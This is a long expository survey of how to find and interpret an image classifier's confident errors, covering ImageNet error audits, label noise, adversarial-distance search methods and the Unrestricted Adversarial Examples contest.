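Sorting by loss puts A far ahead of B, but sorting by confidence puts B first. C has a higher loss than B even though it is classified correctly, because with a thousand classes a classifier can be right with a confidence of only 0.04. In *Classifier Diagnostics*, a programming exercise from Calvin University, students have to explain why a classifier gets some of its highest-loss images right. That classifier is 99.6 per cent accurate, so a list of twelve images can easily include all of its mistakes and some images it got right.

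A confident error always has a fairly high loss, since it leaves little probability for the label. But a high loss doesn't require high confidence, because the classifier may divide its probability among several wrong classes, as it must for photograph A. With only two classes this can't happen, so both methods rank the errors in the same order.

Sorting mistakes by loss is better for finding wrong labels, because a wrong label usually gets very little probability, whether or not the classifier is sure what the picture shows. Errors that would reach a user are easier to find by sorting on confidence, since the user sees the predicted class and its confidence but not the correct answer. If a system sends every answer with confidence below 0.9 to a person for checking, the person will catch the error on A, but the one on B will go through.

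*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019) argues that the probability of the true class predicts failures better than confidence does. With K classes, a true-class probability above 1/2 guarantees that the classifier is right, and one below 1/K guarantees that it is wrong, but confidence guarantees neither. The true class of a new image is unknown, so the paper's method learns to estimate the true-class probability from the training set.

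### Every mistake of two leading models

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed all the mistakes without sorting them first. They started with ViT-3B, a vision transformer with three billion weights, trained first on a very large image collection at Google and then on ImageNet. Its top-1 accuracy was 89.5 per cent. They tested it on 20,000 validation photographs for which experts had already listed acceptable classes besides the original label. Even with those classes counted as correct, ViT-3B made 676 apparent mistakes.

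The five researchers acted as the panel. No earlier model had made 221 of the predictions, so each researcher judged all 221, and they discussed every disagreement before taking a majority vote. Some cases required research, such as a plain yellow car that ViT-3B had classified as a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, then found pictures of the same model of taxi there. They concluded that in 140 of the 221 cases the prediction was correct or the label was wrong.

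They then went through the other 536 apparent mistakes and removed another 158. In total, 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes, or 44 per cent, were correct, unclear, or the result of a faulty label. The paper's title refers to a photograph of unbaked dough, labelled "dough", that one model classified as a bagel.

The panel sorted the remaining 378 mistakes into four categories. They later did the same for Greedy Soups, a model made by averaging the weights of several trained networks, which has a top-1 accuracy of 90.9 per cent.

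| Category | Example | ViT-3B | Greedy Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained: two similar classes | A wall clock called a sundial | 64.0% | 69.1% |
| Out of vocabulary: the object resembles the predicted class but has no ImageNet class | A chinchilla called a hamster | 14.3% | 10.4% |
| Spurious correlation: the surroundings suggest an absent object | A desk with a monitor and mouse called a desktop computer | 13.8% | 12.9% |
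| Non-prototypical: an unusual example of its class | A stove called a hamper | 7.9% | 7.6% |

They also rated the severity of each mistake. A mistake is major if someone who knows the class definitions would find it obviously wrong, such as calling dough a jigsaw puzzle. Confusing a kuvasz with a Great Pyrenees, another breed of large white dog, is minor. About 41 per cent of ViT-3B's mistakes were major, compared with 36 per cent for Greedy Soups, a difference that could be due to chance.

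Grouping the mistakes by cause worked better than grouping them by class. Most pairs of confused classes occurred only once or twice, and the most common, such as American chameleon and green lizard, occurred only five times. To trace some of the spurious correlations, the researchers looked up the ten training images most similar to a misclassified image. ViT-3B had classified a hammer standing upright outdoors as a shovel, and all ten similar training images showed upright shovels outdoors.

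The review covered mistakes at every level of confidence, so the proportion among the most confident ones could be higher or lower than 44 per cent. The figure also depends on the judgment of five people who say they are not experts on animal species. Their review tool displayed the model's prediction and confidence, which might have made them readier to accept its answer. However, the proportion was similar in two other sets of predictions. The panel found that 92 of 198 new predictions by Greedy Soups were correct or problematic, as were 47 of 100 ViT-3B errors on newer photographs.

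### Sixty-eight major mistakes

Vasudevan and colleagues turned the worst of these errors into a small test set, ImageNet-M. They took the photographs on which ViT-3B made major mistakes and tested three models with different training on them: a network first trained on Instagram pictures, a model that matches images to text without any training on ImageNet's labels, and Greedy Soups. They kept the 68 photographs on which at least three of the four models made a major mistake, and tried to list every acceptable class for each, so that a future model could in principle get all 68 right.

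ViT-3B scored zero because the researchers chose the photographs from its errors. The other three models used in the selection got between 9 and 24 right. Many much weaker networks, some as old as AlexNet, got between 10 and 25, so a low score for any of the four selecting models is weak evidence of how good it is. The best model not used in the selection got 42. The researchers found no statistical evidence that stronger models fix their major errors first.

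### Sorting errors by program

Expert review is too slow to repeat for hundreds of models. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program to do it and ran it on 962. For each prediction that differs from the label, the program asks these questions in order and stops at the first yes:

1. Does the predicted class mean the same as the label, or include it? "Tusker", for example, includes African elephants.
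2. Have experts listed the predicted class as another correct answer?
3. Are the predicted class and a correct class in the same group of similar classes? The researchers drew up 161 such groups by hand.
4. Does the photograph show something that resembles the predicted class but has no ImageNet class? The program looks for similar training images and asks CLIP to choose among names from inside and outside ImageNet.
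5. Did Vasudevan and colleagues list the photograph as non-prototypical?
6. Does the predicted class often appear in photographs together with a correct class?

A prediction counts as correct if the answer to either of the first two questions is yes. An error is less severe if a yes to any other question explains it. The researchers treat errors with no explanation as severe and call them model failures.

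As models become more accurate, they make fewer errors and a smaller share of those errors are model failures, so accuracy understates progress. For man-made objects, this share falls about three times as fast once accuracy, counting any acceptable class as correct, passes roughly 93 per cent. Vasudevan and colleagues were unlikely to see this trend because they studied two models of similar accuracy. They also counted major mistakes, which, unlike model failures, can include confusing two similar classes.

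The program left 62 of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes unexplained, although the panel had assigned each of them a category. It chose the panel's category for 73.1 per cent of the other 316. Most of this agreement was on fine-grained errors, the most common category, where the program matched the panel on 192 of 242. It matched the panel on only 7 of 52 spurious correlations, so its figures for the rarer categories are not very reliable.

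Question 5 also slightly favours strong models. The list of unusual photographs comes from the errors of ViT-3B and Greedy Soups, so if a weaker model fails on an unusual photograph that those two got right, the program may count the error as a model failure. But few errors are of this kind, so the bias is unlikely to explain the overall trend.

### Why wrong labels collect among confident errors

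A classifier that correctly identifies a malamute with 99 per cent confidence appears to make a confident error if the picture is labelled "husky". Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of labels are wrong on average across ten common test sets. They used a method called confident learning to flag labels that conflicted with a model's predictions, and people then checked the flagged examples.

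Faulty labels can account for a larger share of a classifier's apparent errors when its confidence is high. If a classifier is 99 per cent confident on 10,000 photographs and classifies 99 per cent of them correctly, it gets 100 wrong. If 3.3 per cent of the labels are wrong, about 327 of its 9,900 correct answers also count as errors, so faulty labels cause 77 per cent of the apparent errors. If it is 60 per cent confident on another 10,000 photographs and classifies 60 per cent of them correctly, it gets 4,000 wrong, and faulty labels add 198 apparent errors, less than 5 per cent of the total.

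The real contrast is probably smaller, because people mislabel difficult pictures more often, and classifiers are less confident about those pictures. Testing this requires reliable labels for the whole set. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to relabel all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. About 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong, 33.3 per cent of the photographs showed objects from several classes, and 3.8 per cent showed nothing from any ImageNet class.

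Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used these new labels to count the wrong labels among photographs that classifiers get wrong.

| Photographs | Share of the validation set | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% |
| One ResNet-50 wrong | about 25% | 28% |
| All 66 classifiers wrong | 3.8% | 61% |
| Lowest average probability for the label | 3.8% | 58% |

The last row is close to sorting by loss, with the probabilities averaged over the 66 classifiers. None of the rows sorts by confidence in the wrong class, so the rows are only indirect evidence about confident errors.

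Of the 1,892 photographs that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61 per cent had wrong labels, and another 26 per cent had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11 per cent showed a single, correctly labelled object, so most of the photographs were not difficult images.

But these 1,892 photographs account for only about a fifth of all the wrong labels. For the rest, at least one classifier predicted the wrong label and was scored as correct. Wrong labels that a classifier has learned to reproduce don't appear in a list of its errors.

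Wrong labels account for a larger share of a classifier's mistakes as the classifier gets better. On CIFAR-10, where people disagree with only 0.8 per cent of the labels, Guo tested several very accurate classifiers together. In one case, there were only 13 images that every classifier got wrong, and 7 of them had wrong labels.

### Current models and corrected labels

Volkov and colleagues also rescored recent models, leaving out photographs with no ImageNet class and accepting any class their annotators had found. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5 to 77.6 per cent, so almost a fifth of its apparent errors disappeared. The accuracy of EVA-02, which trained on ImageNet's own labels, rose only from 91.33 to 91.38 per cent.

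EVA-02 must have lost about as many correct answers as it gained. On 2,763 photographs that show a single class and were originally mislabelled, it gave the corrected answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for GPT-5.4. EVA-02 had probably learned some of the labelling mistakes from the training images.

Guo found a similar exchange on ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of pictures that a CLIP model got wrong at all 324 combinations of zoom and position. About a third of the benchmark's ImageNet photographs had no correct label, and these accounted for half of the best of 103 classifiers' apparent errors on the ImageNet photographs. But when Guo left them out and accepted only classes that were really in the picture, that classifier's accuracy rose only from 64.3 to 65.3 per cent. The correction turned 26 per cent of its errors into correct answers, but also turned 13 per cent of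 its correct answers into errors.

Current models can do some of the inspection. Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge the labels on photographs counted as classifier errors. When both marked a label wrong, they were right 86 per cent of the time, and together they found 68 per cent of the wrong labels.

The two models did much worse on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ResNet-50 networks misclassify and that people then checked for clear, single objects. A human annotator found wrong labels on 14 of 140 photographs, and the models jointly flagged only one of the 14. This 10% rate of wrong labels is about the same as in ImageNet as a whole, so selecting images that models misclassify need not raise the rate if people check the images afterwards. However, one annotator's judgment of 140 photographs is weak evidence.

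### Confidence from meaningless fragments

Even when the label is right and the error is real, the person inspecting it has to guess its cause, which may not be visible. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, showed that classifiers can be confident about fragments of a picture that mean nothing to people. They call this overinterpretation. The rest of the picture is blanked out, but unlike in an adversarial example, the pixels in the fragment are all original.

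To find such a fragment in a small CIFAR-10 image, they repeatedly removed the pixel whose removal least reduced confidence in the predicted class. They kept the smallest set of pixels that still gave, for example, 99 per cent confidence. On ImageNet, they used gradients to remove many pixels at once.

Inception v3, the network that Kurakin and colleagues attacked in 2016, could reach 90 per cent confidence from an average of only 9 per cent of an ImageNet photograph's pixels. Many of these pixels were near the border. Those for "pizza" came mostly from the plate and the table, and those for "traffic light" came mostly from the sky.

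On CIFAR-10, networks classified images with 95 per cent of their pixels blanked out almost as accurately as whole images (92.5 per cent in both cases for one design) and with slightly higher confidence. Four people who saw fragments of the same size got 19.2 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent expected from guessing.

Carter and colleagues argue that the fragments contain real statistical patterns in the data, because new networks trained only on fragments were about as accurate on other fragments as ordinary networks are on whole images. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a trained network selected which pixels to keep, and their arrangement could itself reveal the class, much as FGSM perturbations leak the label. In one test, a second network with the same design, trained on whole images, classified only 25.8 per cent of the fragments correctly, compared with 94.8 per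 cent for the network that had selected them. But this objection does not affect the finding that the original networks are confident about the fragments.

The networks needed fewer pixels from misclassified images than from correctly classified ones to reach the same confidence. This is surprising because they were less confident on the misclassified images to begin with, and so should have needed more. Someone who sees a misclassified photo of a panda among bamboo and blames the bamboo therefore has only a hypothesis, which they could test by removing the bamboo and running the classifier again.

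A CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks still confidently classified meaningless fragments. Averaging the outputs of several networks helped somewhat, because different networks rely on different fragments. Randomly blanking a fifth of the pixels during training and testing also increased the size of the fragments needed for a confident classification. For one network design, this blanking lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 92.5 to 91.0 per cent but raised it on corrupted ones from 69.4 to 75.5 per cent.

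## Searching unlabelled images for confident errors

Examining a classifier's worst mistakes requires a labelled test set. A hospital that buys a diagnostic classifier may have only its own unlabelled images, and it has to pay someone to label each one it wants to check. Confident errors are especially expensive to find, and people rarely double-check them.

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, use a filter for hate speech on web pages to show why random checks fail. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the filter classifies 95 per cent of each kind of page correctly. A reviewer would then have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that the filter missed. Checking the least confident predictions turns up more errors, but the user already had reason to doubt those. Much of the later literature follows Attenberg and colleagues in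 calling confident errors "unknown unknowns".

### Paying people to fool the classifier

Attenberg and colleagues turned the search into a game. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk submitted web pages and earned a bonus of up to 50 cents when the filter misclassified one. An early version paid the same for every error, and workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the filter had flagged, because these were easier to find. The final version had a separate task for each kind of error and paid more when the filter was more confident in its wrong answer.

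The hate-speech filter misclassified 27 per cent of the pages that workers chose, whereas reviewers found errors in 9 per cent of a sample spread evenly across confidence levels. For an adult-content filter, the figures were 25 and 16 per cent. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the filter was 100 per cent confident. The workers could choose pages from anywhere on the web, so the error rates on those pages do not measure how often the filters fail on the pages they normally process.

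Later projects gave people more guidance. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a system that learns simple rules approximating a model's confident predictions. Workers then look for cases that contradict the rules.

### Which errors should count

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) presented the first algorithm for the task in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. It searches only the inputs that the classifier assigns to one chosen class with confidence above 0.65, and it groups those with similar features and similar confidence. At each step, a multi-armed bandit method selects a group, favouring those that have scored well so far or have rarely been tried, and a person labels a random member. Each confident error found adds one point to the score, minus the cost of labelling.

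The search works only if confident errors cluster. Lakkaraju and colleagues created such clusters by training a classifier on black dogs and on cats of any colour except black. The search repeatedly sampled from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, many of which the classifier misclassified as cats, and used fewer labels on a group of white cats.

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, objected that a search with equal rewards, once it finds a cluster, will keep collecting near-copies of the same error. On their own set of cats and dogs, most of the first five errors found this way were tabby cats near a cage. They proposed rewarding coverage instead:

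reward = sum over all images of (confidence × similarity to the nearest error found)

A second error right beside the first adds almost nothing to this sum. However, the confidence in the formula is that of the surrounding images, not of the error itself, so a search can earn a high reward by finding many unconfident errors. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, found that labelling the least confident predictions first earned more coverage reward than Bansal and Weld's own search on all four of their datasets.

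### The standardised discovery ratio

Maurer and Bennette also objected to counting every error above a fixed threshold. Even a calibrated classifier gets 35 per cent of its predictions wrong at a confidence of 0.65, so a search can collect plenty of errors there without learning anything about the classifier's weaknesses. They borrowed a statistic from medicine, the standardised mortality ratio, which divides the deaths in a group of patients by the number expected from their initial risks. Their version is:

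standardised discovery ratio = errors found / sum of (1 − confidence) over the images labelled

If a person labels 50 images that the classifier labelled with 90 per cent confidence, about 5 of the classifier's labels should be wrong. If 12 are wrong, the ratio of observed to expected errors is 2.4. If the stated confidence were accurate for every image and the errors were independent, only about one search in 300 would find 12 or more errors.

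The ratio is much noisier at higher confidence. Fifty images at 99 per cent confidence should contain half an error on average, so a single error gives a ratio of 2, and at least one error occurs by chance about 40 per cent of the time.

A search can also get a high ratio from a perfectly calibrated classifier. Suppose the classifier labels 1,000 images with 90 per cent confidence and gets exactly 100 wrong. If a search picks out 50 of them, including 12 errors, the other 950 contain 88. The stated confidence is right on average but too high for those 50.

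### Adversarial distance

In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti used perturbations to choose which images to label. The procedure needs no labels until the last step:

1. Run the classifier on every image and record its prediction and confidence.
2. Find a small change to each image that makes the classifier predict a different class.
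3. Average the absolute size of that change over all the pixels.
4. Plot these averages (or their logarithms) against confidence and fit a smooth curve, which gives the usual change at each level of confidence.
5. Subtract the usual change from the actual one. The result is the image's adversarial distance.
6. Ask a person to label the images with the lowest adversarial distances.

Suppose the classifier labels two pictures "cat" with 95 per cent confidence, and flipping a prediction at that confidence usually takes an average change of 0.020 per pixel. If the first picture needs 0.021 and the second only 0.008, their adversarial distances are 0.001 and −0.012. The search would select the second picture first because its label is less stable than the classifier's confidence suggests.

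For the second step, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti used the Boundary Attack, a decision-based attack that needs only the predicted class and does not use gradient signs. It starts from an image that the classifier already labels differently from the original, such as the original with heavy noise added. It then moves towards the original in random steps, keeping the label different. If the classifier mislabelled the original, the altered version may get the correct label, so it is not always an adversarial example in the usual sense.

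Bennette, Maurer and Sisti base their explanation on the brittle features that Ilyas and colleagues described. A picture of a dog might have a pale background that the classifier associates with cats, but also a dark nose that it associates with dogs. A small change to the picture disrupts the brittle evidence, and the classifier then answers "dog" based on the remaining features. On this account, the conflicting evidence should have lowered the classifier's confidence from the start.

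*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that misclassified images tend to lie significantly closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, which is also a simpler reason to expect errors there. But images near the boundary usually get lower confidence too, so searching by distance alone might find only errors the user could expect. Subtracting the usual change is meant to remove this effect.

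In a linear two-class classifier, confidence completely determines an image's distance to the boundary unless clipping interferes, so the subtraction gives every image an adversarial distance of zero. In the earlier example with 1,000 weights of 0.1 or −0.1, every image with a logit of 3 needs the same change of 0.03 per pixel to reach the boundary. The method can therefore find something only where a classifier is not linear.

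### Cats, faces and footwear

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti tested the search on three two-class problems, planting a fault in each. For each problem, they looked for errors among the images assigned to one class.

| Images | Planted fault | Class checked | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | No black cats in the training set | Cat | 81% | 81% |
| Faces | Training in colour, testing in greyscale | Male | 98% | 81% |
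| Footwear | Overfitting: 75 passes through the training set, where 25 would do | Not a shoe | 98% | 94% |

The classifiers were eleven-layer convolutional networks calibrated on validation images. For each problem, the researchers randomly drew 2,000 test images that the classifier had assigned to the chosen class with confidence above 0.65, and gave each search a budget of 50 labels. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. The baselines were the searches by Lakkaraju and colleagues and by Bansal and Weld, a search of the least confident predictions, and a random search.

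On cats and dogs, the adversarial-distance search found about four times the expected number of errors after 20 labels and more than twice the expected number after 50. The other searches found about as many as expected. Adversarial distance also had the highest ratio of found to expected errors on the other two problems. The other searches' ratios were again near 1 on footwear but reached nearly 2 on faces, because the switch to greyscale had made the classifier overconfident in general. A user could have discovered this overconfidence by labelling faces at random.

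The comparison with random search is the most convincing, because both searches chose images with similar confidence and the adversarial-distance search found more errors. Searching the least confident predictions found even more errors, but about as many as their confidence implied.

The first six errors on cats and dogs were dogs with light fur or on a light background, all classified as cats. LIME, a tool that highlights the parts of an image that most support a prediction, marked light-coloured areas in the pictures where it found any important areas. Removing black cats from the training set had apparently led the classifier to associate light colours with cats. This finding is useful because it suggests which other pictures the classifier will get wrong. However, the researchers already knew that black cats had been removed, and someone who didn't know might have seen a different pattern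 in the six pictures.

### How far the result extends

The search becomes less productive as it goes on. If the average confidence of the chosen images stayed the same, a ratio of 4 after 20 labels and 2.2 after 50 would mean that the last 30 images contained only as many errors as expected. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti suggest using adversarial distance for the first few errors, then switching to a method that uses those errors to decide where to look next. Maurer and Bennette's earlier search learns from errors this way, by fitting a simple model that predicts which images the classifier gets wrong.

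All three faults were large and deliberate, and it is unclear how well the search would find many small ones. The measure is also easier to interpret with only two classes. On ImageNet, the nearest boundary to a husky is probably the one with malamute, so a low adversarial distance might mostly pick out pictures that could belong to either breed. The attack also must query the classifier many times per image, so the search saves labels but needs more computation.

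In a follow-up, *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021) returned to gradient signs with a method meant for any numerical data. They trained a small stand-in network to imitate the target classifier's confidence on 50,000 artificial points, then took gradient-sign steps on the stand-in until the target's prediction changed. They tested this on support vector machines for three small datasets: sentences about films, speech sounds and types of yeast. The average ratio was close to 1 on the sentences, where the classifier was hardly overconfident, and close to 2 on the sounds. It was higher still on the yeast data, where every search gave a ratio above 1.

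The yeast result is hard to explain, because that classifier was linear and its confidence should have determined the distance to the boundary. Errors in the stand-in network or the fitted curve may have determined which points the search chose. The attack as printed also has a flaw. Its loss is the squared difference between the stand-in's output on the altered point and on the original. Before the first step, the loss and its gradient are both zero, so the sign step would leave the point unchanged, as with some of the ballots. The code presumably differs from the description.

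### Larger networks

In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested a related idea on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using networks of up to 101 layers. They measured the Euclidean distance the Carlini–Wagner attack had to move each test image to change the network's prediction, then sorted the images by this distance into ten equal groups. Average confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. The gap was generally larger for images whose predictions were easy to change and close to zero for the hardest.

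On ImageNet, however, the group of images whose predictions were easiest to flip was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that the larger training set may have reduced overfitting. Confidence also rises with adversarial distance across their groups, so some of the pattern may reflect overconfidence at low confidence levels. Isolating the effect of distance would require comparing images with the same confidence. Their results make the idea plausible for networks much larger than those of 2020, but give some reason to doubt it on ImageNet.

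The method also needs confidence to vary from image to image. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes text classifiers whose confidence is almost always near 1, or almost always near its minimum. The Boundary Attack could still measure distances for such classifiers, but a curve of distance against confidence would be nearly useless. The 2021 version would also have trouble because its stand-in learns from the confidence values.

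Networks trained to resist attacks might also behave differently, because they are usually less confident. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) confirmed this across 71 pairs of robust and ordinary networks. Reviewers asked Bennette and colleagues how their search would perform on defended classifiers, but the team had no time to test it.

Research on language models has also tried to correct such errors. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) reports that retraining BERT, a language model from 2018, on synthetic examples reduced its confident errors on a question-answering task, especially the most confident ones.

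### Images that change class after one step

The idea that images whose predicted class is easily changed expose a classifier's biases came partly from Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*. They took up to ten small gradient-sign steps on each image. Their prototypes for each class were the images that the network still classified correctly after ten steps, and their criticisms were those whose predicted class changed after one step. A criticism fits poorly with what the network has learned about its class, but it need not be an error.

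They applied this to ResNet-101 and the ImageNet class "basketball". In the training images, 53 per cent showed at least one black person and 55 per cent at least one white person. Among the prototypes they inspected, 78 per cent showed at least one black person and 44 per cent at least one white person, and among the criticisms the figures were about 20 and 90 per cent. They then found pairs of similar pictures on the internet that differed mainly in the players' skin colour. The network classified those with black players as basketball and gave the others different labels. The pairs are a useful check because the prototypes and criticisms could differ in many other ways. However, the researchers chose the pairs to test for this bias, so they do not show how often it changes the network's label. Stock and Cisse also found that the network often classified street lamps against a blue sky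 as traffic lights.

Their evidence that this selection helps people understand a network is weaker. Participants saw six images from each of six classes and were asked which class a new image belonged to. They got 57.1 per cent right with adversarially chosen prototypes and criticisms, and 49.8 per cent with random images. Each figure has a margin of about 3.2 points. This matches the standard error for the roughly 230 answers per condition, so the 7.3-point difference could be chance. With the two other selection methods, adding criticisms lowered the score, from 53.2 to 50.6 per cent and from 52.4 to 49.4, although Stock and Cisse write that it always helped.

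### Generating confident errors

A set of images may contain few confident errors. In *BAYES-TREX*, Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021) searched the 10,000 MNIST test digits for errors made with at least 85 per cent confidence and found 84. When they relabelled these by hand, they found that 60 had wrong labels, which left 24 real errors.

Their method, Bayes-TrEx, generates new images instead. It starts from a program that produces realistic images, and it samples them with a probability proportional to:

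(how typical the image is) × exp(−(confidence − 1)² / (2 × 0.05²))

Here the confidence is the probability the classifier assigns to a chosen class. The second factor is 1 at full confidence but about 0.14 at a confidence of 0.9, so the classifier is confident about nearly all the samples. The first factor gives more weight to images that could plausibly occur, whereas an ordinary attack may produce patterns that no camera would record.

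Booth and colleagues look for errors using an image generator that has not learned the chosen class. If a generator has learned every digit except 1, any image that the classifier confidently calls a 1 should be a mistake. This method needs no human labels, but some of the images counted as errors were 8s so thin that a person might also read them as 1s.

The method is more reliable with CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, because each scene is generated from an exact list of its objects. The classifier gave 97.1 per cent confidence that one scene contained a sphere when it had none. A map of the most influential pixels highlighted a small red cylinder, and when the researchers removed the cylinder, the confidence fell to 0.1 per cent. Bayes-TrEx also produced scenes in which the classifier confidently detected two cylinders that were not there, an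 error that never occurred among 15,000 test images.

The more accurate of two models can also be less reliable when it is confident. Booth and colleagues compared a digit classifier trained on photographs of house numbers with one that had also adapted to unlabelled MNIST digits. Adaptation raised accuracy on MNIST from 61 to 71 per cent. But on 100 generated images per model, chosen for high confidence, the adapted classifier was right 72 per cent of the time and the original 80 per cent. With so few images, the difference could be chance, but both classifiers were right far less often than their confidence of nearly 100 per cent implied.

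Bayes-TrEx depends heavily on the image generator. Booth and colleagues either trained a generator on small greyscale images or wrote the rules for drawing scenes by hand, and they say the sampling works only when a few numbers can describe an image. A generator may also miss kinds of images that occur in practice.

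## Ranking models by their confident errors

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (September 2018), Brown, Carlini and colleagues at Google Brain and OpenAI proposed a contest that would judge classifiers almost entirely by their confident errors. Defenders would have to build a classifier that tells birds from bicycles and "never makes a confident mistake", whatever picture an attacker submits.

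Attackers did not have to stay within ε of an existing photograph. In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) suggest taking new photographs, rendering birds with 3D software or using a generative model. Brown, Carlini and colleagues argued that the usual attacks cover a tiny part of what a classifier might see. They estimated that at most one in 10^4,494 possible images lies within 16 brightness levels of an ImageNet test photograph, though their formula gives about one in 10^47,354. Almost all possible images are meaningless noise, so neither number measures how many recognisable pictures the usual attacks leave out.

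### The rules of the contest

If attackers can submit any picture, nobody knows its correct label in advance. The organisers therefore planned to show each picture to at least three people. A picture would count only if all of them answered "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The bird or bicycle also had to fill at least half the image, with no part hidden or cut off, and it could not be a toy or a painting. These rules avoid most of the wrong labels that collect among confident errors in ordinary test sets. However, they exclude pictures that a real system would have to recognise, such as a bicycle half hidden behind a parked car.

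The classifier answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". It makes a confident mistake if it names one class and all the judges name the other. Defenders can use any rule for when to abstain, so every answer of "bird" or "bicycle" counts as confident, regardless of the probability the classifier assigns to it.

A classifier that always abstained would never make a mistake, so the organisers added a requirement on a private set of clean pictures. They worded it in three ways:

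- The classifier must reach 80 per cent accuracy.
- It may abstain on at most 20 per cent of the pictures.
- It must have perfect accuracy on 80 per cent of them.

A classifier that answers all of 1,000 clean pictures and gets 100 wrong passes the first two tests, but it fails the third if any of those errors is among its 800 most confident answers. The third test fits the contest's aim best because it counts confident errors on clean pictures as failures.

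Attackers would get the defence's code and weights and could submit up to ten pictures a day. A single valid picture would be enough to break a defence and win the attacker a small prize. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize pool. This format cannot rank the losing defences, because a classifier that fails on one odd photograph counts as broken just like one that fails on thousands.

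The rules also let a classifier label only pictures that closely resemble the organisers' own and abstain on the rest. The private test set makes it harder to memorise which pictures those are, but a classifier could still win this way and be of little use with photographs from another source.

### The warm-up and what followed

Before offering prizes, the contest's organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs, supplied 1,000 pictures within a max-norm limit. A search over rotations and shifts supplied another 1,000, and the Boundary Attack 100 with small Euclidean changes. The contest's GitHub page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, listed each entry's accuracy at 80 per cent coverage, which is its accuracy after leaving out the 20 per cent of answers in which the model was least confident.

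| Entry | Date | Clean | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on ImageNet, undefended | September 2018 | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| ResNet trained on birds and bicycles, undefended | October 2018 | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| TRADESv2 (Zhang and Li) | January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN (Qin and Uesato) | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

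Abstaining hardly helped the undefended networks, because SPSA and the Boundary Attack made them confident in wrong answers. Resisting one kind of attack did not guarantee resistance to another. On a two-digit version of MNIST, a PGD-trained network scored 19.6 per cent against SPSA and zero against the other two attacks.

A perfect score in the warm-up is weak evidence that a classifier never makes confident mistakes. Brown and colleagues demonstrated this with a sham defence they built, which adds random noise to the picture and outputs only 0 or 1 for each class. It stopped both attacks. The noise keeps moving the boundary that the Boundary Attack tries to follow, and the all-or-nothing output masks the gradient, leaving SPSA no slope to measure. The Boundary Attack set is also small, at 100 pictures. A classifier that answers all of them and has a true error rate of 3 per cent on such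 pictures would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

In a status note from April 2020, reproduced by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, the organisers wrote that they were checking Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing the full contest. The project's code last changed on 17 September 2020, and its Good First Issue listing, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, still showed that date in December 2025. The prize phase apparently never began, so no defence faced attackers who could submit whatever they liked.

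### Costs that averages hide

The contest is based on the premise that some errors do far more harm than others. Brown and colleagues give the example of a home assistant that interprets its owner's words as a request to text someone a sensitive message. The assistant can ask if it is unsure of the name, but if it is confident and wrong, it sends the message to the wrong person.

Average accuracy does not measure how many of a model's errors are confident ones. Suppose two classifiers each get 9,800 of 10,000 images right, and a person checks the 1,000 least confident answers of each. The first classifier has 10 errors among its unchecked answers and the second has 100. If a check costs $1 and an unchecked error costs $1,000, the first classifier costs $11,000 and the second costs $101,000.

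The argument is stronger when there is an attacker, who needs to find only one confident error and can then submit that picture repeatedly.

### Two calibrated models

Counting confident errors can still rank models badly. Suppose model A classifies 10,000 images, all with a confidence of 0.99, and gets 100 wrong. Model B classifies the same images with a confidence of 0.60 and gets 4,000 wrong. Both are perfectly calibrated.

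Sorting all 4,100 errors by confidence puts A's 100 errors first. With a threshold of 0.9, A has 100 confident errors and B has none, but only because B's confidence never reaches 0.9. B is wrong forty times as often as A. The list also leaves out the 9,900 correct answers that A gave with the same confidence as its errors.

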